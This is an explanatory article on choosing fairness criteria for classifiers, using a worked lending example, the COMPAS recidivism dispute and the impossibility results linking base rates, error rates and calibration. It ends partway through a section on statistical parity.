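# Choosing a fairness criterion for a classifier: individuals, groups and the worst-off

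## What a classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. Most classifiers now in use are computer programs fitted to past records, such as the files of earlier borrowers. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use them to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release before trial or a further medical check. A fairness criterion is a condition, usually numerical, that such decisions must meet to count as fair. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) write in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that dozens of criteria have been proposed in the last decade, with no agreement on which is right. Many compare protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, that makes discrimination unlawful or suspect. Others compare individuals, and some are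 based on how the worst-off people fare.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier of this kind usually works in two steps. The program gives each person a score, typically an estimate of the chance that they will, for example, repay a loan, do a job well or be arrested again. Someone then picks a cut-off, and everyone at or above it gets one decision while everyone below it gets the other. The score is a prediction, but the choice of cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. American lenders commonly set the cut-off for prime-rate loans at a FICO credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850. By Procaccia and de Raaij's figures, that score corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

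An invented lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and its program gives each of them a score of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Each score is the applicant's true chance of repaying, so in either group, 90 of every 100 people with a score of 0.9 would repay. Group A has 500 people at 0.9, 250 at 0.5 and 250 at 0.1, while group B has 250 at 0.9, 250 at 0.5 and 500 at 0.1. Therefore, 450 + 125 + 25 = 600 people in group A would repay, and 225 + 125 + 50 = 400 in group B would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome, here repayment, so the base rate is 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

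The lender gains 1 on every loan that the borrower repays and loses 3 on every default. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *p*, the lender can expect to make

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3,

which is zero at *p* = 0.75. A loan to someone at 0.9 brings in 0.6 on average. At 0.5 the lender loses 1 on average, and at 0.1 it loses 2.6. So it approves the people with a score of 0.9 and refuses everyone else. It uses one cut-off for both groups and has no need to know who belongs to which.

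### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Each applicant has a decision (approved or refused) and an outcome (would repay or would default), which gives four combinations. Here, "positive" means approved and "negative" means refused. A decision is "true" if it matches the outcome and "false" if it doesn't.

| | Decision and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | approved, repays | 450 | 225 |
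| False positive (FP) | approved, defaults | 50 | 25 |
| False negative (FN) | refused, would have repaid | 150 | 175 |
| True negative (TN) | refused, would have defaulted | 350 | 575 |

The lender approves 500 people in A, of whom 450 repay, and 250 in B, of whom 225 repay. A false positive costs the lender money, while a false negative harms an applicant who is refused a loan they would have repaid.

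Raw counts are hard to compare when groups differ in size or make-up, so analysts turn them into rates. The same count can be the numerator of several rates, which differ in their denominators.

| Rate | Formula | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | of all applicants, the share who would repay |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | of all applicants, the share it approves |
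| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | of those who would repay, the share it approves |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | of those who would repay, the share it refuses |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | of those who would default, the share it approves |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | of those it approves, the share who repay |

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are the easiest pair to confuse, because both depend on the number of false positives. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who received a positive decision, while the positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive decision who have the outcome.

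Unlike any real lender, the invented one also knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A real bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to. The industrial psychologist Robert Guion ran into the same problem with hiring tests in 1966. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that an employer can observe success or failure after hiring someone, but at the time of hiring has only a model's estimate of the chance of success.

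### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these rates became a public dispute in May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry credits that dispute with starting the current literature. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. According to *Machine Bias*, the scores are based on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not among the questions, though one asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told the reporters that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes the score less accurate.

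COMPAS has no cut-off like the lender's. A judge reads the score and decides, and the score can strongly influence the sentence. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler saw a high-risk score for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Babler rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. After an appeal, he cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

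For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those awaiting trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Stewart (2022) points out in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime, but arrests were what the records showed. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into "higher risk" to get a yes-or-no prediction. The analysis covered 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

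Here a positive decision is bad for the person being classified. A false positive is someone who was labeled higher-risk but had no new arrest, and this error harms them. For the lender's applicants, the harmful error was the false negative.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
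| Low risk, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

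Northpointe answered by citing the bottom row, which showed that a higher-risk label was about as reliable for one group as for the other. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) quotes the company as saying that a given score means "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This objection has merit, because a judge knows the score but not the future, and so needs to know the chance of a new arrest given that score. The false positive rate is calculated among people who turn out not to reoffend, and nobody can identify them on the day of the hearing. But a defendant who is not going to reoffend can fairly ask how likely the system is to treat them as though they were, and whether that likelihood depends on their race. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom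 ProPublica quoted in its reply to the company, thought the tool could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

The company also argued that an unbiased score produces different error rates when groups have different distributions of risk. ProPublica granted that this was true but "not the whole story". Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited a regression in which Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score with criminal history, age, gender and later arrest held fixed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the regression had only a handful of variables and the questionnaire has 137 items. The remaining gap could come from any of the other items, including those Brennan said were hard to leave out. It is still worth asking whether a court should use those items, but that can't be settled with this regression.

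That September, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published an independent critique, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected to imposing a yes-or-no cut-off on a score designed to express probabilities in three bands. Within each band, they found similar rates of new arrest for white and Black defendants: 29% and 35% in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium, and 73% and 75% in the high. They are right that error rates depend on the cut-off as well as the score. But when ProPublica counted only COMPAS's high band as positive, the gap grew, and Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be in that band.

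Part of the confusion was over denominators. In the table in *Machine Bias*, the row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" lists 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. These are shares of the people in each group who did not reoffend, although a reader would naturally take them as shares of the people labeled higher risk. The same 805 Black and 349 white defendants make up 37% and 41% of those labeled higher risk in their groups, so by that measure the figure is higher for white defendants. ProPublica confused the two denominators in its reply when it described the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants".

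An error in ProPublica's data shows how much the denominator matters. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45% to 36% and the positive predictive value from 61% to 52%, so only about half of the people labelled higher-risk reoffended. The false positive rates do not change, because their denominator includes only people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, and Northpointe's answer roughly holds too, with corrected predictive values of 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

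Both sides had their sums roughly right, but they had chosen different rates. Within months, computer scientists proved that no imperfect score could meet both sides' criteria while the groups' base rates differed.

### An older version of the quarrel

Test designers had faced many of the same questions half a century earlier. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people began to ask whether admissions and hiring tests broke the new law. T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) called a test biased for a group if predictions made from it are consistently too high or too low for the group's members. Cleary checked the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three racially integrated colleges and found no significant difference between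 Black and white students at two of them. At the third, the predictions were too high for Black students, so by this definition the test was biased in their favour.

Others thought this was the wrong thing to check. In the early 1970s, Cole's *Bias in Selection* compared six rival definitions of fair selection. One of them, the "employer's model", is almost the same as the invented lender's rule. The institution sets a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and accepts everyone who reaches it, whatever their group. Cole objected that this suits the institution. If a test predicts poorly for some group, members of that group need a higher score to show the same 70% chance, and good candidates lose out because the test is bad at identifying them. Robert Thorndike had proposed in 1971 that groups' selection rates should be proportional to their success rates, so that if 50% of one group and 80%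 of another could do the job, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. Cole preferred to require that applicants who would succeed if chosen have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists arrived at an equivalent rule in 2016.

Northpointe's defence resembles Cleary's definition because both concern how people with a given prediction turn out. ProPublica's complaint, like Cole's rule, concerns how the system treated people with a given outcome.

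The testing debate was never settled. Robert Linn, one of its participants, identified the reason in 1976: "Values are implicit in the models." Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on quantitative definitions nearly stopped after that year. In 2001, Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no analysis that could settle whether a test was fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) still call the debate unresolved in *The Pokémon Theorem*.

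Anyone who builds a classifier still has to answer two questions of value that came out of that decade. The first is whether to compare individuals or groups. Thorndike thought that a definition based on each individual's predicted success would always conflict with one based on the results of whole groups. The lender's single cut-off is an example of this conflict, because it treats any two applicants with the same score alike but approves twice as many people in A as in B. The second question is what the lender owes the people it decides about. Some of the test researchers came to feel that the search for the right statistic had distracted from finding "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". It may be enough for the lender to discriminate against no one, or it may also owe the worst-off applicants decisions that leave them better off than they would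 otherwise be.

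## Measuring fairness between groups

The lender approves half of group A and a quarter of group B. Whether that is unfair depends on what the two groups should have in common, and there are at least five well-known answers. To write them as formulas, let *D* = 1 if the lender approves an applicant and *Y* = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let *G* be the applicant's group and *S* their score. P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. The condition after the bar specifies the people among whom the share is calculated, and much of the moral disagreement is over that condition.

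### Five criteria and the claims behind them

Statistical parity is the requirement that every group have the same selection rate:

P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B).

The moral claim is that groups should get equal shares of whatever the classifier hands out. This is most natural when what the classifier predicts has no bearing on what people deserve. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers a new cancer drug only to patients with a better than 50% chance of avoiding bad side effects. The drug's trials underrepresented a minority group, whose members suffer side effects more often, so a smaller share of them get the drug. A higher risk of side effects does not make a patient less deserving of a cure, which is an argument for treating the groups at equal rates.

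The same example shows a weakness of statistical parity, which counts positive decisions and assumes that they are good for the people who get them. Baumann and colleagues suppose that a year with untreated cancer is as bad as losing 0.4 of a healthy year, and a year with the side effects is as bad as losing 0.8. Treatment then helps a patient, on average, only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital already treats every patient whose chance is that high, so the extra minority patients it would treat to achieve parity would, on average, be worse off.

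In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck and Heitz (2020) conclude that whether group differences in things like school grades and test scores are just can't by itself determine whether to use statistical parity. They reach this conclusion after considering the natural rule that statistical parity should be used only when those differences come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors.

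Equal opportunity compares only the people who truly have the good outcome:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equality of opportunity partly because statistical parity can rule out even a perfect classifier. If the lender lent to exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, which violates parity. The moral claim behind equality of opportunity is that deserving people should have the same chance of a positive decision whatever their group. Cole had preferred the same rule for selection tests in the 1970s. The rule suits lending if being able to repay is what makes someone deserve a loan. Baumann and colleagues list two assumptions, both open to dispute, that a bank makes if it adopts the rule for men and women: that a loan is worth the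 same to everyone, and that people who would default have no claim the bank needs to consider.

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who lack the outcome:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The argument for equal error rates is that groups should bear the burden of the classifier's errors equally. It fits criminal courts most naturally, since a wrong label there can deprive someone of their liberty, and ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was that both error rates differed by race. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) points out the hidden assumption that everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. For the lender, this means treating a safe borrower scored 0.9 as no more deserving than someone scored 0.1 who happens to repay.

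Predictive parity swaps the places of the decision and the outcome:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B).

Under this criterion, a positive decision should mean the same thing in every group. A bank can check this more easily than equal opportunity, because it needs repayment records only for the people who got loans. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that the criterion is also called the outcome test. It suits cases where someone suspects a decision-maker of holding some group to a higher standard. If a loan officer secretly demanded more of women, the women who got loans would tend to repay more often than the men who did. But average repayment rates can mislead. If the lender lowered its single cut-off to 0.5, then 77% of its borrowers in A would repay and only 70% in B, even though it would still be holding both groups to the same standard.

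Calibration within groups concerns the score and not the decision:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*, for every score *s*.

This criterion requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. It is a natural choice when a person reads the score and then makes their own decision, as judges do with COMPAS. If a score of 7 meant a 50% chance of a new arrest in one group and 70% in another, a judge who read it the same way for both would misjudge the risk for at least one of them. COMPAS could satisfy only the weaker version without the "= *s*", because its scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

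Many papers sort these criteria into three families. Statistical parity belongs to "independence", equal opportunity and equalized odds to "separation", and predictive parity and calibration to "sufficiency". *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) takes these names from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports that independence is the most widely adopted of the three.

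### Changing the lender's decisions

The single cut-off satisfies predictive parity, since 90% of the lender's borrowers in each group repay. The scores are also calibrated, because each is the applicant's true chance of repaying. The other three criteria fail. The selection rate is 50% in A and 25% in B, the true positive rate is 75% in A and 56.25% in B, and the false positive rate is 12.5% in A and 4.2% in B. The true positive rates differ even though the lender applies the same standard to everyone. In A, 450 of the 600 people who would repay have a score of 0.9. In B, only 225 of 400 do, and the lender can't distinguish the rest from people with the same scores of 0.5 or 0.1 who wouldn't repay.

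To close these gaps while still approving everyone scored 0.9, the lender has to lend to some of the 250 people in each group scored 0.5, at an average loss of 1 per loan. The scores don't distinguish those who would repay from those who wouldn't, so the lender chooses among them at random.

For equal opportunity, the lender must approve 300 of the 400 people in B who would repay, or 75%. It has approved 225, so it needs 75 more. Half the people scored 0.5 repay, so it must make 150 more loans, chosen by lottery among the 250 people in B with that score, and each has a 60% chance of getting one. Equalized odds takes 60 extra loans in A and 190 in B, so someone scored 0.5 has a 24% chance of a loan in A and a 76% chance in B. Statistical parity needs no lottery, because the lender approves all 250 people scored 0.5 in B and none in A.

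| Group A / group B | Single cut-off | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 / 250 | 500 / 400 | 560 / 440 | 500 / 500 |
| Approved and repay | 450 / 225 | 450 / 300 | 480 / 320 | 450 / 350 |
| Selection rate | 50% / 25% | 50% / 40% | 56% / 44% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% / 56.25% | 75% / 75% | 80% / 80% | 75% / 87.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% / 4.2% | 12.5% / 16.7% | 20% / 20% | 12.5% / 25% |
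| Positive predictive value | 90% / 90% | 90% / 75% | 86% / 73% | 90% / 70% |
| Lender's return | 450 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Each change fixes one row of the table but makes others worse. Under statistical parity, people in A who would repay are now less likely to get a loan than those in the other group who would repay. All three changes break predictive parity because the groups have different base rates. Calibration doesn't restrict how the lender uses the scores, so it holds in all three cases, but only because the lender hasn't changed the scores themselves.

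The table also makes statistical parity look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that the lender picks the 500 best applicants in B. Picking 500 at random would also satisfy the formula, but only 200 of them would repay. Hardt and colleagues warn that something like this can happen without any ill will, when a lender has too little data on one group to tell its good borrowers from its bad ones.

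### Finding the cut-offs from error curves

With three scores, one can work out these policies by hand. Hardt and colleagues give a general method that takes any finished score and adjusts only the decisions, using separate cut-offs for each group. It requires the joint statistics of score, group and outcome, but not the data behind the score. Unlike the single cut-off, it also requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

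The method starts by working out both error rates at every possible cut-off, separately for each group.

| The lender approves | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| scores of 0.9 | 12.5%, 75% | 4.2%, 56.25% |
| scores of 0.9 and 0.5 | 43.75%, 95.8% | 25%, 87.5% |
| everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

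Each group's ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and joins them with straight lines. A point on the line between two cut-offs represents choosing one of them at random for each applicant. Halfway between the points for the second and third rows, for example, the lender approves everyone scored 0.9 and a random half of those scored 0.5.

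Equal opportunity means choosing points at the same height on both curves. At a height of 75%, A's point is the ordinary cut-off at 0.9, and B's lies 60% of the way from its second row to its third, which is the 60% lottery. When scores vary continuously, each group has a suitable cut-off, so no lottery is needed. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point. The equalized-odds policy in the table is the point where the lender's two curves cross, at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%.

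The lender can also use points other than the crossing. It can always do worse than a group's curve by ignoring some of the information in the score, so it can place both groups at any point underneath both curves. Hardt and colleagues choose the point that is best for the decision-maker. For this lender, that point has a true positive rate of 66.7% and a false positive rate of 11.1%, and it returns 333 instead of 200. Reaching it involves turning away about 56 people in A who have a score of 0.9, among other changes. If the lender may refuse such people, equal opportunity and statistical parity also return more, at 375 and 300. The returns of 300, 200 and 200 in the earlier table therefore assume that everyone scored 0.9 keeps their loan, and a lender that cared only about profit would choose differently.

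Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided among four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. The most profitable policy used a separate cut-off for each race, set at the score where 82% of that group did not default. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of that policy's profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. With the single cut-off, Black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian ones. The reverse was true under statistical parity, as with groups A and B.

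They also defend the cost as a useful incentive. When a lender with a single cut-off can't recognise the good borrowers in some group, those borrowers go without loans. Under equal opportunity the lender bears the cost instead, so it has a reason to find better information. If the invented lender could tell which applicants with a score of 0.5 would repay, it could meet equal opportunity without losing money. This is a good argument where such information exists at a reasonable price, but where it doesn't, the lender keeps losing money or lends less.

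No measure of this kind can show why the groups' rates differ. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two cases. In the first, the best score combines an applicant's record with their race, or with a stand-in for race such as the language they speak at home. In the second, the best score uses only wealth, which differs by race and alone determines the chance of repaying. Many people would object to using race but not to using wealth. Yet race, score and outcome can be related in exactly the same way in both cases, and then every criterion in this section gives the same result for both. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to look closer, not as proof of unfairness.

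### Which groups to compare

Real applicants belong to many groups at once, and a classifier can treat each group equally while treating the overlaps between groups very unequally. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest case, in which a population is split evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier approves only Black men and white women.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
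|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy a fairness criterion for race and for sex separately while treating a group defined by both unfairly. This is called "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts that look fair but favour one party. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts all the Black men and white women but rejects all the Black women and white men. It satisfies statistical parity for race and for sex because it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. If the true outcome is equally common in all four groups, it also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for sex.

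Such violations can also arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a later finding that common techniques for making classifiers fair often satisfy the criterion for single traits but violate it substantially for combinations of them.

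The obvious remedy is to check the combinations too, but one can't insist on fairness for every conceivable set of people. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to groups that a simple rule about protected traits can pick out, such as "Black and female and over 60". For statistical parity, each of these groups must satisfy

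(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The invented lender approves 37.5% of all its applicants and 25% of group B, which is half of them, so B's figure is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625.

Multiplying by the group's share keeps the check from reacting to chance results in tiny groups, but it also makes the check easier for the lender to pass. With a tolerance of 0.0625, the lender could refuse every member of a subgroup that made up a sixth of its applicants and still pass. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) cites Gohar and Cheng's concern that the weighting leaves small groups unprotected even when the unfairness is severe. An auditor can choose a smaller γ, but some group will always be small enough that the lender could treat it unfairly and still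 pass.

Searching for badly treated groups is also computationally difficult. Ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 1,024 cells, and each further trait doubles the number. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is essentially as hard as the known learning problem of predicting the classifier's decisions from protected traits alone more accurately than chance. The two problems are related because a simple rule that predicts who gets refused also describes a group with a high refusal rate. Under standard assumptions, no fast method solves this learning problem in every case, but ordinary learning programs often do well on it in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit and train classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected traits.

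### Multicalibration

Calibration has a similar problem. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, observe that a score can be perfectly calibrated for a group if it gives every member the group's average. Since 40% of B would repay, the lender could score everyone in B at 0.4 and the score would be calibrated. The lender would then refuse all 1,000 of them, including the 250 who have a 90% chance of repaying.

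Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which means calibration on every group in a large collection at the same time. The collection might contain every group defined by up to four items in an applicant's file, and the groups may overlap. For each group and each score *v*, the people in that group with that score must have an average chance of repaying within a small margin of *v*. If some combination of items in the file picks out the 250 good applicants in B, a score of 0.4 for them is no longer acceptable. The algorithm finds a group and a score that don't match the outcomes, moves those people's scores towards the outcomes, and repeats until no mismatch is left. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it can correct any existing predictor without making it less accurate overall.

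Okoroafor (2026) gives a medical example in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. Among a hospital's patients with a risk score of 0.3, about 30% may have the bad outcome, which matches the score, even though the score is too low for older patients and too high for those from a particular clinic. The hospital can't just correct each group in turn, because an older patient from that clinic belongs to both.

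Multicalibration makes a score mean the same thing across overlapping groups, but it doesn't equalize selection rates or error rates. The invented lender's scores are every applicant's true chance of repaying, so they are multicalibrated for any collection of groups, yet the single cut-off still gives B half of A's selection rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think such differences are often appropriate. They imagine a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.8 on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, but they gave the wet city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the dry city's. The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without any fault in the prediction. It helps less in deciding who should bear the harm from uncertainty, because a creditworthy applicant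 can lose a loan over a low score, and a wrong forecast does no such harm to a sunny day.

A score also may not mean the same thing for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu that, unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all the groups that the people it scores belong to. Multicalibration requires calibration only for a chosen collection of groups.

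### The limit set by small samples

A larger collection of groups also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of records needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, against 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records instead of four. The difference appears when the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks, and it disappears when the list of groups is short and fixed. Okoroafor proves that for some collections of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than measuring how far a given predictor is from being multicalibrated. This can make it hard for regulators and other outsiders to check a predictor that a company has trained.

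Even a simple comparison of selection rates becomes unreliable when groups are small enough. The invented lender refuses 62.5% of its applicants, so it would refuse all four members of a randomly chosen group about 15% of the time. Refusing everyone in a group of four is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. An auditor who tested 1,024 groups at the usual 5% significance level would expect about 51 false alarms even if the lender treated every group alike.

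Ferrara and colleagues replace fixed limits on the gap between groups with a statistical test that accounts for group size, and they calculate the smallest group in which the test can detect a gap. If a classifier refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals for the gap to be statistically significant. If it refuses 50% overall, the group needs nine. If it refuses 90% overall, the smallest group that can show a significant gap has 35 members, all of them refused. Ferrara (2026) adds in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard audits often flag noise in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. When a group is below the minimum size, finding no violation is not evidence of fair treatment, because the test would have found none even if the classifier had refused every member.

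## Checking which group measures can be met together

The lender's single cut-off gives the two groups the same positive predictive value but different error rates, and its equalized-odds policy does the reverse. No other lottery could have equalized both, because one equation links the base rate, the two error rates and the positive predictive value. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain why COMPAS could pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's.

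### An equation for the false positive rate

In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *Np* people have the outcome and *N*(1 − *p*) don't. If TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the group has *Np* × TPR true positives and *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR false positives. The positive predictive value, PPV, determines how many false positives come with each true positive, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. At 90%, there is one for every nine. So

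*N*(1 − *p*) × FPR = *Np* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the lender's single cut-off, this comes to

- group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.75 = 12.5%
- group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.5625 = 4.2%

which are the rates counted earlier. The equation assumes nothing about how anyone makes the decisions, so it applies to a loan officer as much as to a program.

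The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) depends only on the group, and is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B. If the lender achieves the same PPV and the same true positive rate in both groups, A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times B's. A better score might let the lender reach a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 75% in each group, but the false positive rates would still be 12.5% for A and 5.6% for B.

If base rates differ, the groups can have equal error rates and equal PPV only when both sides of the equation are zero. Matsui Smola and Smola explain that the classifier then has either no true positives or no false positives. A lender that approved only people certain to repay could have equal error rates and a PPV of 100% in both groups, even if it missed half the good borrowers. The invented lender can't do this, because nobody's score is above 0.9.

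Moving the cut-off doesn't help either, because, as Chouldechova points out, the error rates must differ at any cut-off where predictive parity holds and the base rates differ. Suppose a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, roughly the gap for COMPAS. Then people who would not have reoffended serve 2.4 months longer, on average, in the group with the higher rate.

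### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict arises in the scores themselves, before any cut-off is applied. They consider three conditions, the first of which is calibration within groups. The other two, which they call balance, are versions of equalized odds for scores. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who lack it. The lender's scores are calibrated but not balanced.

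| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 0.783 | 0.675 |
| Applicants who would default | 0.325 | 0.217 |
| All applicants | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The proof takes four steps.

1. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. The 500 people in A with a score of 0.9 have scores that add up to 450, and 450 of them would repay. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people who would repay.
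2. The average can also be worked out from the two outcomes. Let *y* be the average score of those who would repay and *x* the average score of those who would default. Then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*.
3. Rearranging gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The more the good borrowers' scores fall short of 1, the more the bad borrowers' scores must exceed 0, in a proportion that depends on the base rate.
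4. Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. For the lender, *x* would have to equal both 1.5 × (1 − *y*) and 0.67 × (1 − *y*). That is possible only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so everyone who would repay has a score of 1 and everyone who would default has a score of 0.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception. Equal base rates are the other, because step 4 then produces the same equation twice and many values of *x* and *y* satisfy it. The simplest score that meets all three conditions in that case gives everyone the base rate, which is useless, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that a designer can look for the most accurate one instead. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, neither a program nor a person can produce scores that meet all three conditions.

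### Statistical parity against the other criteria

A group's selection rate combines the rates for its two kinds of member: *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, or FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR). If equalized odds holds, only *p* differs between the groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

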